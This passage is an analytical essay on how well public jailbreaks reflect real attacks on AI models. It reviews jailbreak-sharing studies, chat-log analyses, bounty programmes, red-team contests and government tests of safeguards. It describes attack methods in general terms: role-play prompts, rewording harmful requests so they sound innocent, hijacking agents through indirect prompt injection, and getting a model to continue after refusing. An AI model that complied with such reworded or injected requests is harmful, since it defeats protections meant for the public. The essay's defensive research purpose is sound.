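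This is good evidence that old, known attacks make up most of what ordinary computer users face, but much weaker evidence about expert attackers. Allodi and colleagues modelled mass attackers, who go after many low-value targets, and distinguished them from specialised groups that pursue a few valuable ones. Symantec could record only attacks its software recognised, so exploits that evaded detection would be missing. The data are also more than ten years old, and the model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many computers were attacked. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of skilled exploit writers could produce a similar pattern.

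Ransomware groups, which lock up victims' data and demand payment, are a useful test because they want money but can also afford expertise. VulnCheck (2026) reported that 56.4% of the flaws linked to ransomware in 2025 were first discovered because attackers were already using them as zero-days. About a third still had no public or commercial exploit by January 2026. These groups were willing to use exploits that weren't public.

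However, VulnCheck counted flaws, while Allodi and colleagues counted attacks. In VulnCheck's count, a zero-day that a gang used on three companies counts the same as an old flaw that other gangs used on thousands. Most ransomware attacks could therefore still rely on known flaws. A defender who wants to prevent as many attacks as possible should start with those, but one who is most worried about a few very damaging attacks also needs to prepare for zero-days.

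### How far the comparison applies to jailbreaks

Ordinary misusers of AI models face much the same choice as mass attackers, because they have little reason to develop their own jailbreak while a public one works. This strengthens the case for fixing public jailbreaks quickly.

Searchers may also look in the same places. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that when somebody publishes a flaw in one part of a program, others rush to examine that part. If a public jailbreak attracts searchers in the same way, the number of similar reports that follow will partly reflect the publicity. A developer could mistake a large number of reports for a sign that its safeguards are weakest there.

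The biggest difference between software exploits and jailbreaks is the effort needed to make a new one. RAND's exploit developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they had already found into a working exploit. A jailbreak is usually just text, and a language model can write variations of it in minutes. Most jailbreaks therefore resemble the Internet Explorer pair, where the second exploit took almost no extra work. Misusers may keep the same method but change the wording often, so a developer that counts only exact copies will underestimate how much they reuse. If safeguards improve until a new jailbreak takes weeks of expert work, attackers will have more reason to keep the ones they have.

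Patching is also much faster when a developer runs the model on its own servers. A software maker's customers have to install each patch themselves, and one study cited by Allodi and colleagues found that it may take more than six months for a patch to reach 90% of vulnerable computers. An AI developer can change the safeguards for all its users at once, so a known jailbreak need not remain useful for two years, as a typical exploit did. Developers lose this advantage with open-weight models, which people download and run on their own computers.

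A developer that hosts its model can also watch how people use it, because all use, including any jailbreak, passes through the developer's own systems. Software makers usually can't see an attack on a customer's computer, and none of the exploit developers RAND interviewed thought that a buyer's use of an exploit had exposed it. A jailbreak in regular use therefore probably lasts less than the five-year median for software exploits.

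AI models change faster than most software, so the software figure may be an unreliable guide even to jailbreaks that attackers save without using, which monitoring can't detect. Of RAND's 207 exploits, 21 stopped working on current versions because programmers had revised the code, apparently without knowing about the flaw. A new model or classifier could disable a secret jailbreak in the same way, and developers now release new versions every few months. It could also leave the jailbreak working, and the developer would have no way of knowing.

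Finally, a software patch usually removes a specific flaw, whereas a classifier trained on examples of a jailbreak may miss a reworded version. Allodi and colleagues suggest that defenders can sometimes block the one exploit that mass attackers are using and leave other flaws in the same program unpatched. That works when attackers would need a lot of effort to replace the exploit. Rewording a jailbreak takes little effort, so a developer needs to test a new defence on versions that were not in its training data before counting the problem as fixed.

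## What volunteers publish, and how closely it matches other use

Public collections of jailbreaks are the nearest thing AI developers have to the catalogue of published software flaws. But nobody keeps a list of which jailbreaks malicious people went on to use, so researchers have had to look for indirect evidence, such as votes on sharing sites, logs of real chats and interviews with the people who post.

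### Prompts from sharing sites

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of jailbreaks shared online. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, from 803 user accounts.

On Reddit, the researchers chose popular communities whose members labelled their posts by type. On Discord, they used a public directory to find large groups with channels for sharing prompts. They identified jailbreaks mainly by users' own labels, then checked samples by hand. The collection therefore includes only jailbreaks that somebody posted where strangers could find them and, in most cases, labelled as jailbreaks.

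Of the accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active one refined and posted 36 over 250 days.

Many of the jailbreaks were also variations on one another. Shen and colleagues grouped them by similar wording into 131 families. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine members, and these lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days and spread across seven sources. The researchers suggest that people copy and adapt a jailbreak once others have found that it works. Exploit developers described a similar rush after someone publishes a software flaw.

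The jailbreaks varied a lot in quality. Shen and colleagues tried 55 from the larger families on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The average attack success rate was 68.5%, and the best jailbreak reached 99.8%. Some jailbreaks made the model refuse questions it would have answered if asked directly. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these figures are only of historical interest.

An early version of the study, with data up to May 2023, reported that jailbreaks were moving from public platforms to private ones. In the later data, however, more new jailbreak families appeared from September 2023 on websites where users packaged a jailbreak and a model together as a service, while Reddit and Discord served more to advertise them.

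Some users did try to keep their jailbreaks private. One family of jailbreaks took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, so a developer that watched only Reddit would have learned of it months late. Shen and colleagues found comments on Discord in which users asked one another not to post the prompts in public, to avoid detection. The researchers could see this family because the Discord group was fairly easy to join, which may not be true of groups with more to hide.

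### Votes as a substitute for usage data

Developers who train classifiers on public jailbreaks need to know how quickly the training goes out of date. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, tried to measure this. They acknowledge that the most accurate test would use real traffic from AI companies, but privacy restrictions prevented that. Instead, they used archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on whether jailbreaks worked.

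From the votes on 76 jailbreaks, they estimated which ones people might have used on each day of a ten-month period in 2023. They assumed that there were two types of user. Novices choose whatever is well known, so the chance that a novice picks jailbreak i is

nᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼ

where n is a jailbreak's net votes (votes for minus votes against). Experienced users follow trends, so their chance of picking it is

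gᵢ / Σⱼ gⱼ

where g is the speed at which its net votes are rising. Negative values count as zero in both formulas.

In an invented example, an older jailbreak has 300 net votes and gains one a day, while a newer one has 60 and gains nine a day. A novice would pick the older one 83% of the time, and an experienced user 10% of the time. Piet and colleagues drew ten jailbreaks for each day, with each choice equally likely to be a novice's or an experienced user's. They then added jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' data and harmless requests from real chats.

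Piet and colleagues trained a classifier on the first month of data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, but it was easy to keep up to date. Each week they had the classifier label the new prompts, then retrained it on those labels. At a setting where one harmless request in 1,000 caused a false alarm, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, as good a result as retraining on correct labels. They conclude that universal jailbreaks evolve slowly.

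This is encouraging for developers who rely on visible attacks, but it applies only to popular jailbreaks. Votes measure how popular a jailbreak is, not what voters wanted it for. The "experienced" users in the model merely follow the latest trend, whereas an expert attacker might build a private jailbreak and never visit the site. Piet and colleagues also treated the day a jailbreak had the most votes as the day it first appeared and ignored everything before that, so their data omit any earlier period when only a few people knew about it.

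They also left out multi-message attacks, program-generated attacks and narrow jailbreaks, and assumed that attackers do not try to evade the classifier. They justified leaving out narrow jailbreaks partly by their belief that most jailbreaks in real use are universal. Their own work on Shen and colleagues' data casts some doubt on this, because after removing duplicates they judged only about 35% of the supposed jailbreaks to be universal. Another 39% were single-purpose role-plays, often long stories meant to get explicit content out of a model, so many volunteers evidently wanted something that has little to do with weapons or hacking.

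### Jailbreaks in chat logs

Chat logs include messages from people who never post their jailbreaks. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, searched two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They started with single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged as harmful. To remove plain harmful requests, they ran the messages through a lightly safety-trained model and kept the roughly 16,850 that still got a harmful answer.

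The researchers read about 200 of the messages and identified 35 tactics, such as role-play and misleading claims about ethics. GPT-4 then searched all the messages for these and any other tactics. Grouping similar tactics left 5,688 distinct ones, compared with 510 in 666 jailbreaks from the early version of *Do Anything Now*.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that real chats contain a richer variety of tactics than the known collections do. However, their chat sample had 25 times as many messages as the collections but only 11 times as many tactics, and a larger sample would contain more variety anyway. In both sources, each message combined about six tactics. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people who keep their jailbreaks to themselves are more inventive than people who post them.

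The two chat logs had only about 740 tactics in common. One contained 3,903 and the other 2,526, for a combined total of 5,688 distinct tactics. GPT-4 may have made the overlap look smaller than it was by giving one tactic several names. If its grouping was roughly right, most of the tactics in each log were absent from the other, and a third log would probably add many more.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a defence built from one public source works against another. They took a small model with no training in refusals and trained it on a large set of examples that included attacks built from the tactics in the chat logs. This cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind from 71% to 1.7%. The training helped less against the *Do Anything Now* jailbreaks, whose success rate fell from 66% to 14%.

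The chat logs are filtered too, because a message got into the study only if the moderation tool flagged it. The study would therefore miss requests that looked innocent enough to get past the tool, which are the kind a careful attacker tries to write.

### Why volunteers attack models

One common explanation for the bias in public jailbreaks is that hobbyists mainly want an impressive screenshot. Interviews by Inie and colleagues are a partial test of this. They spoke to 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT was released. They first approached the people most active in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking, then asked them to suggest others. The group included researchers, professional security testers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

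More than half of the interviewees said they attacked models simply for fun, mostly in their own time. Many, which Inie and colleagues define as seven to 13 people, described curiosity or play as a major motive, and many were also concerned about the harm that language models might do. One wanted the public to see that OpenAI did not have its technology under control. When asked about outside rewards, many also mentioned social credit. One had reached 100,000 people with a post in which ChatGPT rewrote a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*.

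Showing off was therefore a motive, but not the main one that people reported. This is more convincing because the study recruited the most active posters, who probably care most about an audience. But curiosity sounds better than vanity in an interview, so participants may have played down their wish for attention.

Attacks made for fun or out of curiosity can also differ greatly from those of malicious users. Some participants played games where they tried to get a model to give a recipe for methamphetamine, explain how to raise the dead or plan to turn the world into paper clips. A player can stop as soon as the model complies, while someone who wants to make methamphetamine may have to ask many follow-up questions.

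The volunteers did not search independently. One participant thought the active community was at most a dozen people on Twitter, who borrowed and developed each other's ideas. Professional testers borrowed from the same people. A member of one red team recalled that the team began with academic methods but later started over and did what Twitter users had been doing for the previous six months.

This matters for Anthropic's argument that hobbyists and bounty hunters would soon find any private jailbreak. Many people who build on the same few ideas may explore a narrower range of attacks than a smaller number who work separately. When a professional red team finds the same weaknesses as hobbyists, it may be because they share methods. But the community has grown a great deal since these interviews, and a larger community may explore more widely. Shen and colleagues noted that a single Reddit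 group for jailbreaks gained 12,800 members in six months.

### Pliny's claims about Fable 5

Pliny the Liberator's announcement in June 2026 that he had bypassed Fable 5 shows how hard it can be to tell what a public jailbreak has achieved. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he said he had used a sophisticated method involving several AI agents to get useful information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He published screenshots and what he said were the model's internal instructions.

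Anthropic disputed this, telling SecurityWeek that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It said Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. According to the company, its strongest protections are separate classifiers, which stay on even when someone gets past the model's own refusals. It added that a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous material.

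The point about other models' answers is plausible, because Fable 5 automatically switches to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in sensitive areas, and a user might easily mistake the weaker model's answer for a successful jailbreak of Fable 5. But Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, and its review could find only misuse that its monitoring could recognise.

Part of the disagreement is over what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. Yet the company also counts safety training among its layers of safeguards, and Pliny seems to have got past some of it. If that is enough, he may have had a real jailbreak, but one with little or no capability gain.

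Some later coverage left out these distinctions. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the widely read security blog Schneier on Security, stated as fact that users had got past the restriction on cyberattacks within days.

Less visible jailbreaks may have worked at least as well. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, tests its whole catalogue on each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 of them worked on Fable 5 on the first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The company had to stop testing early when Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after a government directive, so the true number may be higher.

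The fall from 130 to 11 suggests that Anthropic had become much better at stopping known techniques. However, 0DIN sells security testing. Hall also doesn't give the size of the catalogue or say what kind of help counted as a success, which makes the 11 jailbreaks hard to compare with Pliny's. The 11 still show that the most publicized jailbreak isn't necessarily the only one that works, or the most useful.

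Volunteers don't publish everything they find. Some independent researchers describe a universal jailbreak and the models it works on, but send the text only to the developers.

### Old public chats and current private use

The best evidence in favour of public data comes from OpenAI, which could check it against its own private records. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took about 100,000 random conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 from WildChat, one of the two logs that Jiang and colleagues had searched. Sheahan and Carroll had five recent OpenAI models each write a new final reply to every conversation.

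An AI judge then checked the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, including forbidden content, such as help with biological weapons or violence, and failures such as inventing facts or lying about tool use. The researchers compared the results with estimates from at least about 200,000 real conversations per model.

The public chats predicted the rates of bad behaviour fairly well, even though they were two to three years old, two-thirds had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% contained only a greeting. The average prediction was wrong by a factor of 3.6, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. That is a wide margin for a single prediction, but the true rates differed by factors of up to about 10,000. The errors were only 1.86 times as large as those from a similar test that used OpenAI's own recent conversations.

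The old chats even exposed a fault specific to one new model, GPT-5.1. It had learned to use a search tool as a calculator, and it did so about as often in the test as in real use.

This is good evidence against dismissing public data just because it is old or comes from volunteers. But Sheahan and Carroll measured how often models fail, mostly in ordinary conversations, not how attackers behave. WildChat's users agreed to let their chats be published in return for free use of the models, and someone planning a serious crime would have good reason to refuse.

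Even a perfect match on average rates would reveal little about very rare users. If one conversation in a million came from an expert attacker, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain no such conversations about 90% of the time, and OpenAI's comparison sample of 200,000 would contain none about 82% of the time. The two samples could therefore agree closely while both missed the attackers.

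The public chats were also much less reliable for predicting failures in agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out many steps. Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure most closely related to such work as for the others. An attacker using a model to break into a network would be doing agentic work, so a developer has particular reason to be careful with old chat data when considering such attacks.

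### Requests that sound like crimes

Even studies of real jailbreaks often combine them with artificial requests. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write most of their forbidden questions, and Piet and colleagues took their requests mainly from existing research datasets. Developers and researchers also use standard sets of harmful requests to measure model safety. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue that these sets are unrealistic because the wording of the requests makes the harmful intent obvious.

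AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used sets of harmful requests, both contain many phrases such as "without getting caught", which a real criminal would have no reason to include. Both sets are also repetitive. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-copies of others in the set. By a looser measure of similarity, only 11% were unique, compared with 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

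Golchin and Wetter then reworded the requests to remove the obvious language while keeping the harmful aim, and tried both versions on ten models. They added a third set, StrongREJECT, to check whether the result held beyond the first two.

| Test set | Average attack success rate, original wording | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% |

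Allowing several attempts at rewording raised the success rate to between 90% and 100% on every model studied. These included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which are no longer among the strongest models. A language model judged whether the answers were harmful and practical, so some might be of little use to a real attacker.

The change is still large. A developer that saw only the first column would think its model was fairly safe, when the model was mostly reacting to the wording. Red teams that start from these standard requests can make the same mistake, even if their jailbreaks are inventive.

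Golchin and Wetter are less convincing about real attackers. They write that even people with very little skill rarely use such obvious language, but they base their view of attackers on earlier literature, not on records of actual misuse. Jiang and colleagues had to filter plain harmful requests out of their chat logs, so some users evidently do ask bluntly. Capable attackers probably don't, since they can see that blunt requests get refused.

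## What bounties and contests reward

A developer that pays for jailbreaks can choose the targets, decide who may take part and define what counts as success, whereas volunteers choose their own targets. These rules strongly affect which jailbreaks the developer hears about. A programme that finds nothing serious is reassuring only about the kinds of attack it paid for.

The table compares the main programmes. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs public contests on a website called the Arena.

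| Programme | Target | Who can enter | What counts as success | Prize | Participants and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier bounty, 2024 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Applicants with an invitation | Detailed answers to ten fixed questions | Up to $15,000 per report | About 183 active testers; nobody got all ten answers |
| OpenAI's biology bounty, July 2026 version | Dangerous help with biology | Approved applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | A universal jailbreak that passes a fixed challenge | $50,000 | No figures in the announcement |
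| Gray Swan's agent contest with the UK's AISI, 2025 | 22 models working as agents | Anyone who registered | Any of 44 listed violations on any model | $171,800 in total | Almost 2,000 people; more than 62,000 successes |
| Gray Swan's relaunch contest, October 2026 | Agents that read hidden instructions | Members of the public | Hijacking an agent | $300,000 in total | No figures at launch |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 bounties, 2026 | Help with hacking | The public in one contest, vetted testers in another | Getting the model to complete set hacking tasks | Cash, amount not given | Two narrow jailbreaks, no universal one |
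| Anthropic's cyber disclosure programme, 2026 | Help with hacking from Fable 5 | Anyone | Any potential cyber jailbreak | None | No figures at launch |

### Prizes for any success

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 19 Arena contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes. In the first contest, 631 people attacked 25 models for a share of $40,000 (Gray Swan, 2024).

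The 2025 contest was much larger, with about 1.8 million attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how contestants attacked AI agents that had simulated tools, such as a shop or a store of medical records. Contestants tried to make the agents commit 44 specific violations, such as disclosing another patient's records, and every model failed repeatedly on all of them.

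Under the rules of Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, about three-quarters of the prize money depended on how many successful attacks a person made. An easy success counted as much as a hard one. The whole prize fund came to less than $3 per success.

Contestants got credit only once for each violation on each model, so after breaking the easy models they had to move on to the hard ones to earn more. Gray Swan (2025) reported 110,089 chats with the most resistant model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 76,228 with the least resistant, Llama 3.3 70B, even though attacks on Llama succeeded more than four times as often. Crediting each violation only once per model may therefore be enough to prevent the streetlight effect that Feffer and colleagues found among crowdsourced testers.

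The rules also gave people a reason to look for universal jailbreaks, because a text that works on many targets saves time. Most successful attacks were specific to one violation and one model, but some worked widely with few changes. One template succeeded on 33% to 58% of the violations across five models.

The contest was less useful for measuring what the very best attackers could do, because anyone who could have broken something much harder had no way to show it. The top five people all finished with 924 successes, probably the maximum, so speed decided their ranking.

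Organisers can change what people look for by changing the definition of success. Gray Swan later ran a contest on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something another person's agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Contestants had to hijack the agent without its user noticing. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reported that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks and that none of the 13 models withstood them all. In Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025), which had a $100,000 prize fund, traditional hacking skills mattered as much as skill with AI. By contrast, Gray Swan told entrants to a small contest at a hacking conference, "The more interesting your attack, the better," and offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks that most impressed the judges.

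The October 2026 contest was again about indirect prompt injection. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, described it as Gray Swan's largest yet. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI, a sponsor, also called it the most realistic, because contestants attacked agents running on the same software that companies use in their products.

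NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, considers such contests a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack. These contests are good evidence about attacks one person can make by hand, but the 2025 rules banned automated tools. Indirect prompt injection also differs from a jailbreak, where the attacker is the model's own user.

### Prizes for a universal jailbreak

In its 2024 bounty, Anthropic gave every tester the same ten questions and paid more for each additional answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that an answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give. Testers sent in 113 reports after an estimated 4,720 hours of work. Under a stricter standard, requiring about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no tester got answers to more than six questions,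 even with all of that tester's reports combined.

A fixed list of questions partly addresses the concern about streetlight bias, because testers can't choose an easy question and stop there. Letting them choose would have made a big difference, since more than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question and only four contained an answer to the hardest.

Testers still found the grading easier to exploit. In most of the best reports, they either reworded the questions to sound harmless or got very long answers that scored points through volume. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. When they gave a sample of the testers' prompts to a model with no safety training, only about 16% succeeded, probably because the testers had changed what the questions meant.

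The classifiers also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made them too strict for normal use. In the separate public challenge described earlier, four people got answers to every question.

Sharma and colleagues used their most successful tester to estimate how much the safeguards would hinder someone making a weapon. They assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, someone who needs help with ten steps has a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of getting detailed answers to all of them. But an expert who already knew eight of the steps would have a 36% chance of getting the other two. A prize for universal jailbreaks is therefore a good test of protection against novices but a much weaker one for experts.

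OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also asked for breadth, but in a narrower form. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten questions from a new chat without setting off moderation, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. The larger prize for a single prompt makes sense if the main worry is novices, who can copy one text more easily than a series of them, but an expert attacker would hardly care how many prompts it took.

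OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but cut the list to five questions, so a jailbreak had to work on fewer questions to count as universal. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the prize and made the bounty ongoing.

A bigger prize can pay for a longer search. Suppose a tester has a chance p of winning a prize B and could otherwise earn w an hour. The search is worth up to

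p × B / w

hours of the tester's time. With invented figures of a 5% chance and $100 an hour, a $25,000 prize justifies 12.5 hours and a $50,000 prize justifies 25. A criminal group that expected to make $1 million from the same jailbreak could justify 500 hours. Many testers enjoy the work and will spend longer than this, but a prize for only the first winner also lowers p, because somebody else may get there sooner. Anthropic's 2024 bounty paid out $95,000, or about $20 for each estimated hour of testing.

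### How one buyer values a jailbreak

0DIN has published a formula for ranking the jailbreaks it buys. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each one a score from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of developers whose models the jailbreak works on, M is the share of models it works on, R is the share of subjects it can unlock, and F is the average quality of the answers. R is zero if the jailbreak works for only one kind of content.

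Breadth across subjects, models and developers makes up 70% of the score. A jailbreak that gives perfect answers, but only on one subject and on one of 31 models, from one of five developers, scores about 3.5. A jailbreak that works on every model and subject, with answers of 70% quality, scores 9.1. This ranking is reasonable for a company whose customers use many different models, but an attacker who needs one kind of help from one model would prefer the jailbreak that scores 3.5.

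The formula also leaves out how hard a jailbreak is to detect, which matters a lot to anyone who plans to use it for months. 0DIN compares its score to CVSS, the severity score for software flaws, but CVSS has been a poor guide to which flaws attackers use.

### Fable 5's tests before launch

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic tested its safeguards against hacking with public and private bounties, hired testers and an automated attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the tasks, which included exploiting software flaws and developing ransomware. Earlier Claude models could usually complete these tasks, so if Fable 5 failed at one, the safeguards would normally be the reason.

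In the public bounty, contestants attacked Claude Opus 4.8, which had safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June 2026 they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two narrow ones, both on simpler tasks. In the private bounty, on Fable 5 itself, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded.

These results are impressive, but Anthropic lists several reasons for caution. Contestants had no API access, so they couldn't connect their own programs to the model to run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after the classifiers blocked them. The private bounty was short, and its entry checks limited the number of attempts.

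The public figures work out to about 36 seconds per attempt. This suggests many quick tries and few long campaigns, although an attempt may have been only one message in a longer conversation. The number of attempts can also be misleading. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later study of Anthropic's bounties, counted only users whose requests the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, because the others might have been using the programme for something else.

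Even if all 2,000 submissions fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.15%, with 95% confidence, assuming the submissions were independent and equally likely to work. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success. Attackers who are better than the contestants could succeed more often.

The private bounty was so difficult that Anthropic began paying testers by the hour to keep them interested. Hourly pay suits a long search better, because a tester who spends a week on an unusual idea earns money even if the idea fails.

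Testers with more freedom got further. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, used its own software and repeated attempts to get Opus 4.8, with Fable 5's safeguards, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it. It found no universal jailbreak. The UK's AISI made progress within hours, as the next section describes. Two other companies failed on every task they tried, one after about 20 hours on ransomware.

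Anthropic's automated attacker could split up a task, go back after a block and continue for up to 400 turns. It completed 5% of a set of short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. This is good evidence that the new safeguards stop more than the attacks that contestants happened to try.

An unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the partner's single-message requests for help with cyberattacks. Hall reported 11 working jailbreaks from 0DIN's catalogue, which doesn't necessarily conflict with this result. None of the five standard tests 0DIN uses to score jailbreaks is about hacking, so those 11 may have unlocked other kinds of content.

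### What bounties leave out

Bounty hunters have some advantages over real attackers. In 2024, Anthropic told its testers how the system worked and, for most of the programme, which of their answers had passed. The testers could also trigger the classifiers repeatedly, which would put an ordinary user's account at risk.

Bounties are a poor test of account checks and monitoring. A malicious user may need a false identity, several accounts and the patience to avoid attention. Bounty hunters need none of these because they have permission to attack. The 2025 agent contest banned multiple registrations.

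The rules may also exclude attacks that combine models. In the Fable 5 bounties, testers could use other models, but the model under attack had to do all the important intellectual work, so that it was clear whose safeguards had failed. A real attacker can give each part of a task to whichever model will do it, much as Brown and colleagues used a weaker model to divide up the work for a stronger one.

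Time is another limit. Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but a state group could keep trying for months.

Few programmes require expertise in the harmful subject. For its 2024 bounty, Anthropic chose questions that would not themselves spread dangerous knowledge, and a language model graded the answers. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this grading did not reliably distinguish harmless knowledge from practical help. An expert might recognise that one short answer supplied the missing step in a plan, but a report containing only that answer would earn little.

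The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacks on agents take much more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. A fall in successful reports could therefore mean that safeguards have improved, that fewer capable people are looking, or both.

### Jailbreaks with nowhere to go

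Some capable people never enter a bounty, and others find a jailbreak that no bounty covers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain why such people struggle to report what they find in an August 2026 essay in the magazine AI Frontiers. Many developers offer no official way to report a jailbreak. Nearly all existing programmes require very broad non-disclosure agreements, and developers often keep their criteria for grading reports secret.

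According to the essay, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded them from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Google considers a disclosure programme the wrong solution because such problems take long-term work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Peng and colleagues' experiment supports their view, at least for variations on known techniques.

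Testers in Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers need the company's permission to discuss jailbreaks, even ones it has already fixed. Its cyber programme for Fable 5, run through the bounty platform HackerOne, has no non-disclosure agreement. People may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risks does. The cyber programme makes it easy to report a jailbreak someone already has, but it doesn't pay, so people have little reason to spend weeks looking for one.

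The essay also argues that developers have reasons to play down or ignore reports. A successful jailbreak is embarrassing, and a written record of a danger could help someone who later sues. Researchers benefit when others take their findings seriously, and both Barton-Cooper and Gleave have found jailbreaks. An independent judge would help with both problems. The essay proposes an organisation that would receive reports, grade them, warn every affected developer and allow publication after a limited time. CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the US, has done similar work for software flaws since 1988.

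They also want developers to publish their grading criteria. This would make disputes easier to settle, but publishing detailed criteria would also make the grading easier to exploit. The testers in Anthropic's 2024 bounty exploited the grading without seeing the criteria.

Nobody knows how many jailbreaks go unreported, but some kinds are more likely to be missing than others. People can post an amusing, low-risk jailbreak on X, but someone who finds one for biological weapons and won't sign a non-disclosure agreement cannot publish it safely and may keep quiet. The missing reports may therefore include some of the most serious jailbreaks, found by some of the most careful people. A less careful person might sell such a jailbreak, a risk Anthropic has acknowledged.

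Reports of jailbreaks that work on several companies' models are also likely to reach only one company, because the agreements do not clearly allow the tester to warn the others. Better reporting channels would bring in some of the missing reports.

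## Tests of how far expert effort outruns public attacks

Expert testers know the public jailbreaks and can also invent new ones, so their results help show what a developer would miss by watching only public attacks. Expertise adds little if public jailbreaks already work on a model. But when those fail and an expert still gets through, a developer relying on them would think the model safer than it is.

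### Minutes and hours at the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares tests of two unnamed models, released six months apart, on biological misuse, one of the best-protected subjects. The first model took an expert 10 minutes because a public jailbreak worked on it. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

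The two times come from different models, so they don't show how much better an expert's jailbreak is than a public one on the same target. They do show that public jailbreaks can be a good guide to one model's weaknesses and a bad guide to another's. An expert didn't need a new attack to break the first model. A developer that tested the second model with only public jailbreaks might have thought its safeguards were sound, although a specialist could break them in about a working day.

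The institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would.

UK AISI's 2026 results are similar. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.5 system card that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check the final set-up because of a configuration problem in the version it was given. In February 2026, UK AISI also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. According to Anthropic, the institute also made progress against Fable 5 within hours, but that is a looser standard than finishing a universal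 jailbreak.

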